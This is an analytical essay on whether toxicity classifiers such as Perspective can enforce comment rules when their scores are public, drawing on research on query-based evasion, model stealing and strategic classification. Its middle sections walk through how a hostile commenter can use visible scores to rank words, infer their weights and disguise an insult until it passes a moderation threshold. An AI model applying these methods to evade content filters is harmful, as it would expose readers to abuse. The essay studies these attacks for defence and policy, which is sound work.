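# Can learned classifiers enforce speech norms when anyone can see their scores?

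## What a toxicity score is and who can see it

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a piece of text toxic. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a higher estimated likelihood. Newspapers and forums use these scores to help decide which comments to publish, which to hold back and which to show a human moderator first. The best-known classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened to outside users in February 2017 and will shut down on 31 December 2026. Websites reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Jigsaw also ran a demonstration page where anyone could type a sentence and see its score. The page helped critics look for the classifier's mistakes, and it could have helped trolls just as much in looking for wording that would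 get through.

### From ratings to a score

A classifier of this kind learns from comments that people have rated. Jigsaw collected comments from places such as Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid raters to judge them. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes panels of ten who placed each comment on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make people leave the conversation. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs more of the procedure from interviews and Jigsaw's published material. Raters first had to pass a test on examples with known answers. At least ten of them then judged each comment without seeing the conversation around it. They also marked whether the comment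 was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity, and most of these labels became separate scores.

Engineers then use the ratings to train a neural network. If six raters out of ten call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes that reproduces Jigsaw's later developer documentation. Engineers adjust the network until its output for each training comment is close to the label, and the network can then score comments that nobody has rated. The training sets grew over the years, and Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained Jigsaw's replacement model on 38 million labelled records.

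According to an explanation from Jigsaw that a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that the score expresses likelihood, not severity. So a mild insult that everybody recognises as rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute even the "8 out of 10" reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments in which half were toxic, and real comment sections aren't split that way. Suppose a score of 0.75 is a probability under that even split, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the comment is toxic. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. Real scores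 need not follow this calculation exactly, but a site that takes 0.75 to mean "three readers in four" may be far wrong.

### Thresholds and errors

A site's editors choose a threshold, the score above which the site acts on a comment. If a reader writes "Only a fool would trust this columnist on bus lanes" and the classifier scores the comment 0.75, a site with a threshold of 0.7 would hold it for a moderator, while a site with a threshold of 0.9 would publish it at once.

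Jigsaw suggested both of these thresholds to social scientists as close to typical moderation practice, according to the documentation that ModsysML reproduces. How a platform uses the scores depends largely on how many moderators it has. In Jigsaw's example, a platform with a few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and review the rest. A publisher with a large team might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's prediction is uncertain.

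Any threshold produces errors. A false positive is an acceptable comment that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive comment that it passes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more abuse through. In slides from 2019, Jigsaw showed that a naively trained model gave a score of 0.82 to the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today," which would be a false positive at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

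*New york times alphabet comment moderation*, from The Verge Today, gives an example of false negatives at the New York Times. On one day in 2017, readers sent more than 8,300 comments to the paper's opinion section. If the paper had approved every comment that scored 10 per cent or lower, about 1,500 would have gone up without review, and human moderators would have flagged 22 of those. That error rate, about 1.5 per cent, is low, but the threshold was very cautious and left some 6,800 comments for people to read. The readers also wrote before the paper had launched the system, so they had no reason to aim for a low score.

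### Why a score is not a rule

Whether either site made an error with the bus-lane comment depends on its rules. If the rules forbid insults to the paper's writers, the site with the 0.9 threshold let abuse through. If they allow rough treatment of columnists and protect only other commenters, the site with the 0.7 threshold held up an acceptable remark. The score can't settle this, because it predicts how people will react to a comment and doesn't define what they may write. Commenters can read a rule like "Do not insult other commenters" before they post, and moderators can cite it in answer to a complaint, but "Do not score above 0.7" is of little use to either.

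Jigsaw's scoring method widens the gap. Its public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues note that the raters' instructions joined these conditions with "or", so rudeness alone was enough. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so an insult between old friends gets the same score as the same words sent to a stranger. The model also predicts the reaction of a composite reader, although readers differ. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

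Jigsaw came closer to modelling a site's own rules in its work with the New York Times. The newspaper shared 16 million moderated comments dating back to 2007, and Jigsaw trained models on the moderators' decisions. One model estimates how likely the Times is to reject a comment. Even these models learned more from the moderators' habits than from the newspaper's rules. Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, recalled that moderators had rejected most of the comments under a single broad tag, "inflammatory". Rieder and Skop found that other news outlets later used the rejection score on their own sites, where the Times's standards had no particular authority.

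### What a writer can see

A classifier is least exposed when writers learn only whether their comment appears. This is label access, though a writer whose comment disappears may not know whether software or a moderator removed it.

A warning before posting reveals more. Coral Talk, commenting software that ran on the sites of nearly 50 publishers by its owner's count, uses Perspective to give such warnings. According to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a writer whose comment exceeds the threshold gets a warning and a chance to revise. If the new version falls below the threshold, the software posts it. If not, the comment goes to a moderator, who sees the score. The writer therefore learns that the draft exceeded the threshold, but not by how much, before it is posted or sent to a moderator.

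With score access, each query (a submitted text) returns the number itself. Perspective let developers apply for a key, which their own programs could use to submit comments and retrieve scores. Jigsaw charged nothing, though Hartmann and colleagues call its criteria for accepting applicants opaque. Perspective also had a demonstration page that required no key. Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, an archived version of Perspective's home page, has a box where visitors could type a sentence and see a percentage.

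A model is most exposed when anyone can download it, because users can run as many tests as their computers allow and the maker sees none of them. Jigsaw has not released Perspective's models, though Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to. But Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, which makes it a possible surrogate model, one on which someone could practise without querying Perspective. Llama Guard, another downloadable model, takes its definition of forbidden content from a written policy that the user supplies.

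These levels can overlap. A newspaper may show its commenters only the decision while a public page lets anyone get scores from the same classifier. The public score does not include the threshold, which each site sets for itself. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* documents a default of 0.8 for Coral's software. The forum software Discourse let administrators set separate thresholds for warning a writer and for flagging a post to moderators. Sites could also combine several of Perspective's scores or work with Jigsaw on a version trained on their own comment history, and many had moderators and other checks. Somebody who sees 0.75 on the demonstration page therefore does not know whether a given newspaper will publish the comment, but can be fairly confident that a comment scoring 0.05 will get past the same classifier, if not past a moderator.

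### Perspective from launch to closure

According to Rieder and Skop, the project began when its developers met women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Google's February 2017 launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, proposed that publishers could flag comments for their moderators, show writers the likely effect of their words as they typed, or let readers sort comments by toxicity. The New York Times, which had been testing a version, was then reviewing about 11,000 comments a day by hand and could open only a tenth of its articles to comments.

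Within days, Hosseini and colleagues used the demonstration page to show that small misspellings could lower an abusive phrase's score. Slee (2017) argued in *Machining politeness* that pictures don't change to trick image-recognition software, but people who write comments might well change their wording to trick a classifier. Jigsaw saw the page's openness as an advantage, and in its 2019 slides it credited the public demonstration with helping the team to "find and fix problems".

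Publishers adopted the tool anyway. Roberts (2017) reported in *Fortune* that the New York Times launched Moderator, a system built on Perspective, in June 2017. The newspaper hoped to have 80 per cent of its articles open to comments by the end of the year, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation, is aiming* (2017). Digital Trends reported that Moderator was approving around 20 per cent of comments and that people still reviewed those it flagged. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

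Perspective's makers had never advised sites to let it work alone. When the toxicity model was still an English-only alpha version, Conversation AI, the research effort by Jigsaw and Google's Counter-Abuse Technology Team that produced the models, wrote: "We do not recommend using the API as a tool for automated moderation". The team said the models made too many errors. It expected them to miss forms of toxicity that were not in their training data and to flag harmless comments that resembled past toxic ones. Google researchers and a co-author repeated the advice in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), where the summary sheet for Perspective describes it as "Not intended for fully automated moderation." The word "fully" leaves room for arrangements like the one at the Times, where software approved the comments that looked safest and people decided about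 the rest.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives three reasons for closing Perspective: AI capabilities have evolved, there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's mission is moving on to new challenges. It does not list evasion as a reason. Researchers who relied on Perspective's scores lose a shared tool, but other classifiers with visible scores will remain. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, for example, documents a service that returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each of a list of harmful categories.

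### What "trusted to enforce" could mean

A site might let a classifier remove or publish comments with no person involved, a use that Perspective's makers warned against. If the classifier wrongly approves an abusive comment, readers are exposed to it until somebody notices. Wrongful removal silences a person who may never learn why, and if the errors follow a pattern, it silences some groups more than others. Etim, while still at the Times, warned in an interview for Community Signal's *How The New York Times is Building Thoughtful Comment Sections* that models running without trained human intervention would perpetuate "a cultural cycle of silencing certain people's voices".

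A classifier can be less accurate when it only sorts comments for human moderators. A false positive takes some of a moderator's time, but the comment can still go up. The harm from a false negative depends on how far down the list the moderators read. A comment with a misleadingly low score just waits longer if they read everything, but if they read only comments that score above 0.9, the score alone in effect determines what happens to the rest.

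The mildest use of a toxicity score is to advise the writer. A mistaken warning may annoy the writer, who can still ignore it and post anyway unless the site also holds comments that stay above the threshold, as Coral's software does. Advice is also the only use that requires revealing something about the score, since the writer has to see either the score or a warning based on it.

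## How queries reveal a classifier's weak points

A visible score helps a polite writer tone down a comment, but it also helps a hostile writer keep an insult and change the words around it. A classifier much simpler than Perspective shows how. It gives each word a weight, positive for words that make a comment look toxic and negative for words that make it look harmless, and adds the weights of a comment's words to a starting value of −2. It then converts the total, t, into a score with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns a total of 0 into 0.5 and approaches 1 as the total rises.

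Suppose a comment contains an insult of weight 3.0, a mild word of weight 0.4 and no other weighted words. The total is −2 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the score is 0.80, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 blocks the comment. If the writer adds a word of weight −1.2, the total falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.55, and the comment passes with the insult intact. If the writer instead adds a word of weight −0.3, the score falls only to 0.75 and the site still blocks the comment.

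A writer who can see scores learns from the drop from 0.80 to 0.75 that the weaker word helps a little. If the writer can see only labels, the result is "blocked" both times, and the writer may discard the word even though two words of weight −0.3 would bring the score to 0.69, just under the threshold.

### Ranking words with and without the score

A writer can use k + 1 queries to rank k words that could go into the comment. The first query is the comment as it stands, and each of the others is the original comment plus one of the words. The logistic function always rises with the total, so the word that produces the lowest score has the most negative weight, the word that produces the next lowest score has the second most negative, and so on. Any word that raises the score above the first query's 0.80 has a positive weight, so adding it would hurt the writer's chances.

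The writer can also calculate the weights from the scores. A score p corresponds to a total of ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.80 means a total of 1.39 and 0.75 means 1.10. The difference, −0.29, is the word's weight, apart from rounding. The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a total of 0.85, so the writer has to reduce the total from 1.39 by about 0.55. The writer can do this without further queries by picking the strongest words on the list until their weights add up to enough.

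If each of 20 words is too weak to work alone, a writer with only label access needs 190 queries to test every pair, while a writer who can see scores needs 21 to rank all the words. With labels, it is faster to test words on a comment that the site only just blocks, because a label is informative only when it changes. Deleting the mild word leaves a total of 1.0 and a score of 0.73, which is still over the threshold. Adding the −0.3 word to this shorter comment lowers the score to 0.67, so the comment passes and the writer can tell from the label that the word helps.

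To find a comment near the threshold, the writer can start from a harmless one that passes and change it into the abusive one a word at a time. The first version to be blocked exceeds the threshold by no more than the weight of the last word changed. This takes extra queries but doesn't require seeing a score.

### The attacker's problem

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined this kind of search mathematically, with spam filters in mind, and called it adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker can then submit any other message, but learns only whether the filter blocks it.

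The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how much worse each message is than the one the attacker would most like to send. Lowd and Meek describe a message by its features, such as whether it contains a particular word. A linear cost function gives each feature a weight, multiplies the weight by the size of the change, and adds up the results. A spammer might give a high weight to removing the product's name and a low one to changing most other words. If every weight is 1, the cost function is uniform, and its value is the number of words added, removed or disguised.

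The attacker succeeds by finding a passing message whose cost is at most some fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. If the multiple is 2 and a message needs at least three changed words to pass, any passing message with six or fewer changed words will do. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE 2-learnable" if some method always finds such a message using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. The polynomial condition rules out trying every combination, since 1,000 words that can each be present or absent make 2^1000 messages.

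Some classifiers do resist probing by queries. Lowd and Meek imagine one that passes exactly two messages. It would be useless for comments, but an attacker who starts with the message that is worse for their purposes can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

### Two results for linear classifiers

A linear classifier, like the one in the example above, adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek first consider continuous features, which can take any numerical value. For these features and any linear cost function, an attacker can find a passing message whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, where ε is as small as the attacker likes. With ε = 0.01, the cost is at most 1 per cent above the minimum.

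The method begins with the walk from one starting message to the other, which takes at most one query per feature and ends at a feature that flips the label. By repeatedly halving the range of that feature's value, the attacker gets very close to the boundary between blocked and passing messages. The attacker then moves a known distance from the boundary and measures how much each of the other features must change to cross it. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change needed, so the attacker can work out the relative weights. The best plan is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing any other would have less effect for the same cost. One last search finds how far to change it.

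A word, by contrast, is either in a comment or not. With such yes-or-no (Boolean) features, even finding out whether a word matters can be very hard. A word with a tiny weight flips the label only if the other words bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Deciding whether any combination of words does so amounts to the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a word matters is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

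The attacker doesn't need to know every word's role, though. For Boolean features and a uniform cost, Lowd and Meek give a method that always finds a message within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost. It starts from the passing message and lists how it differs from the message the attacker wants to send. The attacker undoes any change the message can pass without, and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. The search stops when neither move works.

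In the word-weight example, suppose the writer gets the comment through by adding three words of weight −0.2, for a score of 0.69. Dropping any one of them raises the score to 0.73, so all three seem necessary. But if the writer replaces two of them with the word of weight −1.2, the comment still passes, and the writer can then remove the third, leaving one added word instead of three.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the search stops with more than twice as many changes as the best solution. Every change is necessary, so if the attacker removes one, the rest fall short of the required reduction. There are still at least twice as many of them as in the best solution, which does achieve the reduction, so some pair must contribute less than the best solution's strongest single change. Replacing the pair with that change would have worked, so the search could not have stopped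 there. The argument requires every change to matter equally to the attacker. Lowd and Meek prove nothing comparable for Boolean features when some changes matter more than others, as they do to a writer who cares much more about the insult than about the rest of the sentence.

A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek ran an improved version of the Boolean method against two linear filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could choose from 1,000 words, the median search took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list. With 23,000 words, the median was 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other. More than half of the messages found needed at most 17 per cent more word changes than the minimum, and none needed over 50 per cent more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never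 found a first word that flipped the label, which made up 16 per cent of runs for one filter and 28 per cent for the other.

By the k + 1 calculation, an attacker who could see the same filters' scores would need about 1,000 queries for the short lists and 23,000 for the long one, plus one for each word already in the message. That is roughly 5 to 25 times fewer than without the scores. The true advantage may be smaller, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, and they showed in a separate spam experiment that knowledge of the subject reduces the number needed.

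### Beyond straight boundaries

A linear classifier separates blocked from passing messages with a flat boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to some classifiers with curved boundaries. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex and a ring is not. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the blocked region or the passing region is convex. Linear classifiers qualify, and so does a detector that passes only what falls within a fixed distance of normal behaviour.

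Nelson and colleagues also avoided working out the classifier's weights. If the blocked region is convex and the cost is linear, the attacker can pick a trial cost and test messages that each change one feature, up or down, by enough to reach that cost. This takes at most 2D queries for D features. If the classifier blocks all of these messages, it must also block every lower-cost message, because those lie between them and a convex region contains everything between its points. The attacker then tries a higher cost. If one passes, the attacker has a usable message and tries a lower cost. Suppose the attacker initially knows only that the lowest-cost passing message costs between 1 and 100 units. Six rounds then bring the attacker within 10 per cent of the minimum, which takes at most 12,000 queries for 1,000 features.

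Other cases are much harder for the attacker. When the passing region is the convex one, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs on the order of D^5 queries for D features, or 10^15 for 1,000 features. If the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance and the blocked region is convex, the number of queries can grow exponentially. By their bound, getting within a factor of 2 with 102 features takes at least (4/3)^50 queries in the worst case, or about 1.8 million. For messages, though, they regard linear cost as the natural measure because it resembles a count of edits.

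The theory guarantees less for neural networks, which need not be convex-inducing. In a list of open problems, *Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues) points out that a classifier may have several disconnected passing regions, and that one could lie very close to the attacker's preferred message without any search finding it. This weakens the guarantee more than it hinders the attacker, because a troll can use any passing comment that still insults its target, even if a closer one exists.

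Labels can also be enough to copy a classifier. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if the defender could learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker can too. The attacker collects messages with the classifier's own labels and trains on those. A learning method that worked for the defender will work on these labels because the classifier itself is a model of the right type and fits them perfectly. The copy is sure to agree with the original only on the kind of messages the attacker collected, and may differ on the odd wordings that evasion tends to produce.

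Some classifiers reveal less per label than others. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker who knows the learning method but not the training examples, and who wants a procedure that fools the classifier on many inputs. They ask how many label queries this attacker needs to do half as well as someone who knows the classifier completely. On a simple artificial task, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example requires a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set, because each label reveals only a small part of the boundary. They suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks are far less secure. Their result also gives a site little assurance against someone who wants to get a single comment through.

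### What the number saves

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) directly measured the difference between score access and label access. They tried to copy the whole classifier, a more ambitious aim than evasion. One target was two-class logistic regression, the same formula as in the word-weight example, trained on data about subjects such as income, diabetes and mushrooms. With d features, the attacker must find d weights and one starting value. Each score, once converted back into a total, gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all.

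In the experiments this took 41 queries on average, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. With labels alone, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries, fifty times as many. A rougher copy, which agreed with the original on more than 99 per cent of inputs, took 827 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar gap for small neural networks with 20 hidden units. An average of 5,410 queries produced copies that were more than 99.9 per cent accurate when the networks returned scores, while copies made from labels took 108,200 queries and were about 99.2 per cent accurate on test data. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the counts are a poor guide to how many queries it would take to copy Perspective. Copying a classifier also generally takes more effort than evading it, because an evader only needs to know about the words that might go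 into one message.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether less precise scores would help by rounding them and repeating the attack on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels. Perspective's demonstration page showed a percentage, which is a score with two decimal places. In the word-weight example, this rounding would hide a word of weight −0.03, since the score would still round to 0.80, but it would not hide the word of weight −0.3.

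Querying a newspaper's comment system is also harder than querying a demonstration page, because each query is a comment submitted from some account, possibly to a human moderator. As Nelson and colleagues observe in *Classifier Evasion*, many queries use up resources and arouse suspicion, and an operator can limit them. The writer can avoid these problems by trying 20 words on a public score page and then submitting one finished comment to the newspaper, with a score below any likely threshold.

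### Where comments differ from the theory

In the word-weight example, a word has the same effect wherever it appears, but Perspective and other modern classifiers are neural networks, which use context. The word "kind" might lower the score of "a kind reader" and not change the score of "some kind of idiot". Two words that each lower a score by 0.05 on their own might lower it by only 0.02 together. A ranking from k + 1 queries therefore holds only for the comment the writer tested, and it may change as soon as the writer adds the first word.

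The writer can deal with this by ranking the remaining words again after each addition. Choosing three words from a list of 20 this way takes 1 + 20 + 19 + 18 = 58 queries. A person could still do this by hand, but the result isn't guaranteed to be close to the smallest change that would work.

The fifty-fold gap between scores and labels also does not carry over to modern text classifiers. *TextHacker* (2022) is an attack that replaces words and uses only the classifier's labels. In tests on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, it came close to or beat some score-based methods with the same number of queries. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of labels such attacks need, and *LBA* (2026) presents a label-only attack on text for cases where the attacker can make few queries. The score makes the search easier, but how much easier depends on the model and on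 how well the attacker uses each answer.

A more basic difficulty is that the edit has to preserve the meaning. A uniform cost function counts "Frankly, you are an idiot" and "You are not an idiot" as one added word each. The second might well get a lower score, but it no longer insults anyone, so it is not evasion. An attacker can't identify such edits by querying the classifier, because a query returns only its estimate or decision, and neither shows whether readers would still take the same meaning from the words.

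Automated attacks often fail to preserve the meaning of the text they edit. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that researchers should ask people whether an edit preserves the meaning, and accept it only if the average answer is at least "agree". By that standard, many published attacks look weaker than their success rates suggest. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowdworkers tended to disagree that word substitutions from several attacks kept the meaning. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports an average rating of 2.11 out of 4 for how well altered texts preserved the original meaning.

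People do better at this than those ratings might suggest. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tried to make a classifier misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, changing one word at a time and seeing the model's response after each change. They produced many successful edits that kept the meaning. The results were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but the workers needed far fewer attempts. The study tested only sentiment, so it gives no success rate for toxicity. But a commenter using a public score page works in much the same way, reading the new score after each edit and judging, without querying the classifier, whether the insult is still there.

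## Whether keeping the classifier secret helps

A site could try to stop this kind of testing by hiding its scores, or by saying nothing about its classifier. Researchers in strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, have shown that such secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. But their standard cases are loans, exams and job applications, and the argument is much weaker for trolls.

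### Rules that allow for gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) describes the basic problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can then spend money or effort to change the features it measures. In one example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' house, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find this out can improve their child's chances by filling the attic with books that nobody will read.

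Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change to its features. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is therefore worth 2, so Contestant will do it whenever the cost is less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which its decision matches the true label of the original features. Filling an attic with unread books doesn't change the pupil, so if the books alone got the pupil in, Jury has made an error.

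An operator who publishes a classifier's cutoff can allow for gaming by raising it. Suppose people are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 10, those at 5 or above deserve to pass, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2 without becoming more deserving. If the operator announces a cutoff of 5, everyone at 3 or above can reach it, so 20 per cent of people pass who shouldn't. If the operator announces a cutoff of 7 instead, everyone at 5 or above can reach it and no one below 5 can. The rule then makes no errors, although the fifth of people who score between 5 and 7 must make an effort to get a result they already deserved. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a similar case in which moving the published cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

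When a classifier uses many features, the operator has to know how hard each change is to make. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a given state is equally hard to reach from any starting point, as with having 100 books at home, the best rule is a cutoff on that difficulty. The operator can then efficiently find a nearly optimal cutoff from labelled examples. Without that condition, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard.

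Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They defined the cost of a change as the business a spammer would lose by making it. Removing a link to malware would lose a lot of business because the message would no longer serve its purpose, while adding a few words would lose almost none. No spammers took part, so the researchers calculated how they would respond. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and when their cost estimates were partly wrong.

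### The price of opacity

In the game, Contestant knows the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens if the operator builds a rule to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. People still try to pass, but they have to guess the rule from the results they see around them.

Suppose the operator in the example keeps the cutoff of 7 secret, and people believe it is 6.8. Those who score from 4.8 to 6.8 raise their scores to 6.8, just short of the real cutoff. Those from 6.8 to 7 think they have already passed and stay where they are. The operator therefore rejects everyone who originally scored from 5 to 7, all of whom deserved to pass and would have passed under a public rule. They make up 20 per cent of people, although only 2 per cent start between the imagined cutoff and the real one.

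An error in the other direction does much less harm. If people believe the cutoff is 7.2, those from 5.2 to 7.2 move up to 7.2 and pass. Only those from 5 to 5.2 don't try, because they think the cutoff is beyond their reach, so the operator wrongly rejects 2 per cent.

Ghalme and colleagues write f for the operator's rule and f̂ for the rule that people believe in. The error err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom the operator misjudges when it uses f and they respond to f̂. The price of opacity is

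err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the error under secrecy minus the error under openness. It is 20 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

The disagreement set contains everyone to whom f and f̂ give different results before anyone moves. The enlargement set contains everyone whose final result under f depends on whether they responded to f or to f̂. When people believe the cutoff is 6.8, the disagreement set runs from 6.8 to 7 and the enlargement set from 5 to 7. The enlargement set is much larger because people move only as far as they think they must, so they gather at 6.8, where f and f̂ disagree.

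The price is certain to be positive if

P(E) > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁,

where P(E) is the share of people in the enlargement set, f\* is the most accurate rule the operator could use if people knew it, and ε₁ is the extra error of the rule the operator actually uses. The error of f\* and ε₁ add up to err(f, f), so the enlargement set has to contain more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong.

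Everyone in the enlargement set passes under openness and fails under secrecy. Failing the people who didn't deserve to pass corrects errors, but secrecy can't correct more errors than the open rule made. Failing the rest creates new errors. Suppose the open rule gets 3 per cent of people wrong and the enlargement set is 20 per cent of people. Secrecy then corrects errors for at most 3 per cent and creates them for at least 17 per cent, so the error rate rises by at least 14 points.

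The price can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces error. Ghalme and colleagues found this with artificial data drawn from two overlapping bell curves, where secrecy kept its advantage however many examples people had to learn from. In the earlier example, suppose the operator makes no allowance for gaming and uses a cutoff of 5, which people believe to be 4.8. Undeserving people who could have reached 5 stop at 4.8 and fail. Those already between 4.8 and 5 also fail, because they think they pass and don't raise their scores. The error is zero, compared with 20 per cent if the cutoff were public, so the price is −20 points.

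So secrecy hurts an operator who has raised the cutoff and can help one who hasn't. The price of opacity also compares the same rule when secret and when public, not the best secret system with the best open one. If people knew nothing and changed nothing, a secret cutoff of 5 would sort everyone correctly, and nobody would have to reach 7. Secrecy causes errors when people know enough to react but not enough to react well, and the operator doesn't know what they believe. An operator who knew that people were aiming for 6.8 could lower the real cutoff to 6.8 and cut the error from 20 per cent to 2.

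### The loan experiment

Ghalme and colleagues measured how much secrecy reduces accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They counted an applicant as creditworthy if Prosper's credit grade was B or better, and used six features that applicants might be able to change, such as available credit and bank card use. An ordinary classifier reached 84 per cent accuracy on the unaltered data. The method of Hardt and colleagues came close to that when simulated applicants knew the rule and responded to it.

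The researchers then hid the rule. Each simulated applicant saw a sample of past decisions and used it to train their own model of the rule. With small samples, hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open rule would have approved were rejected. With 4,096 past decisions each, far more than any real applicant would see, the error rate was still about 4 points higher than under the open rule.

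Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could test what applicants would learn from their friends and their friends' friends. One simulated applicant had a good enough record for a loan, but almost all of her contacts had failed to get one. She concluded that she had to change her features, and was denied the loan because she did. Another could have qualified with a small change but had too few contacts to find out. The researchers calculated how rational applicants would behave and did not observe actual borrowers, but the results show that secrecy can hurt qualified people who lack good information.

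### Complying and gaming

The closest equivalent in a comment section is a harmless writer whom the classifier flags by mistake. Suppose a site lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 to catch partly disguised insults. Someone whose blunt but acceptable comment scores 0.6 now has to reword it. If the site hides the score, the writer can't see how much rewording is enough and may change too little and fail again, like the people who stopped at 6.8.

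This assumes that the site has left a margin for gaming. Secrecy may help a site that adopts one of Jigsaw's suggested thresholds without working out how far an abusive writer will go to game the score, just as it may help the operator with the cutoff of 5.

There may not even be a margin that works. In the example everyone can move by the same amount, but a troll may be willing to spend longer on a comment than an ordinary reader. Suppose undeserving people can move up by 4 and deserving people by only 2. A cutoff of 7 then lets through everyone from 3 to 5, and a cutoff of 9 shuts out everyone from 5 to 7. Both cutoffs, and any between them, misclassify 20 per cent of people, and any other cutoff does worse.

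The model also fits speech badly because Hardt and colleagues judge every decision against the features a person started with, whereas a site cares about the comment that readers will see. For example, a commenter might write "Only a fool would trust this columnist on bus lanes" on a site that forbids insults to its writers. Changing this to "I wouldn't trust this columnist on bus lanes" removes the insult and complies with the rule, while changing "fool" to "f.o.o.l" keeps the insult and evades the classifier. Both changes count as gaming under the model, and passing either version is an error, because the original comment contained an insult.

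In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) separate the two kinds of change. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. The teacher sees the marks but not how the students earned them.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's two marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one mark and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the other. Matching an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the student does better by studying if the teacher weights the two marks properly. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of studying and leave 12 minutes to raise the marks further. Kleinberg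 and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then lead the student to only study.

A toxicity score used alone is like the only mark in a course. If disguising an insult lowers the score more per minute of effort than deleting it, a rule based on the score alone rewards disguise, whatever the threshold. A moderator who reads the comment adds a second mark, which improves if the insult is deleted but not if it is disguised. By the same theorem, some weighting of the two marks would then favour deletion.

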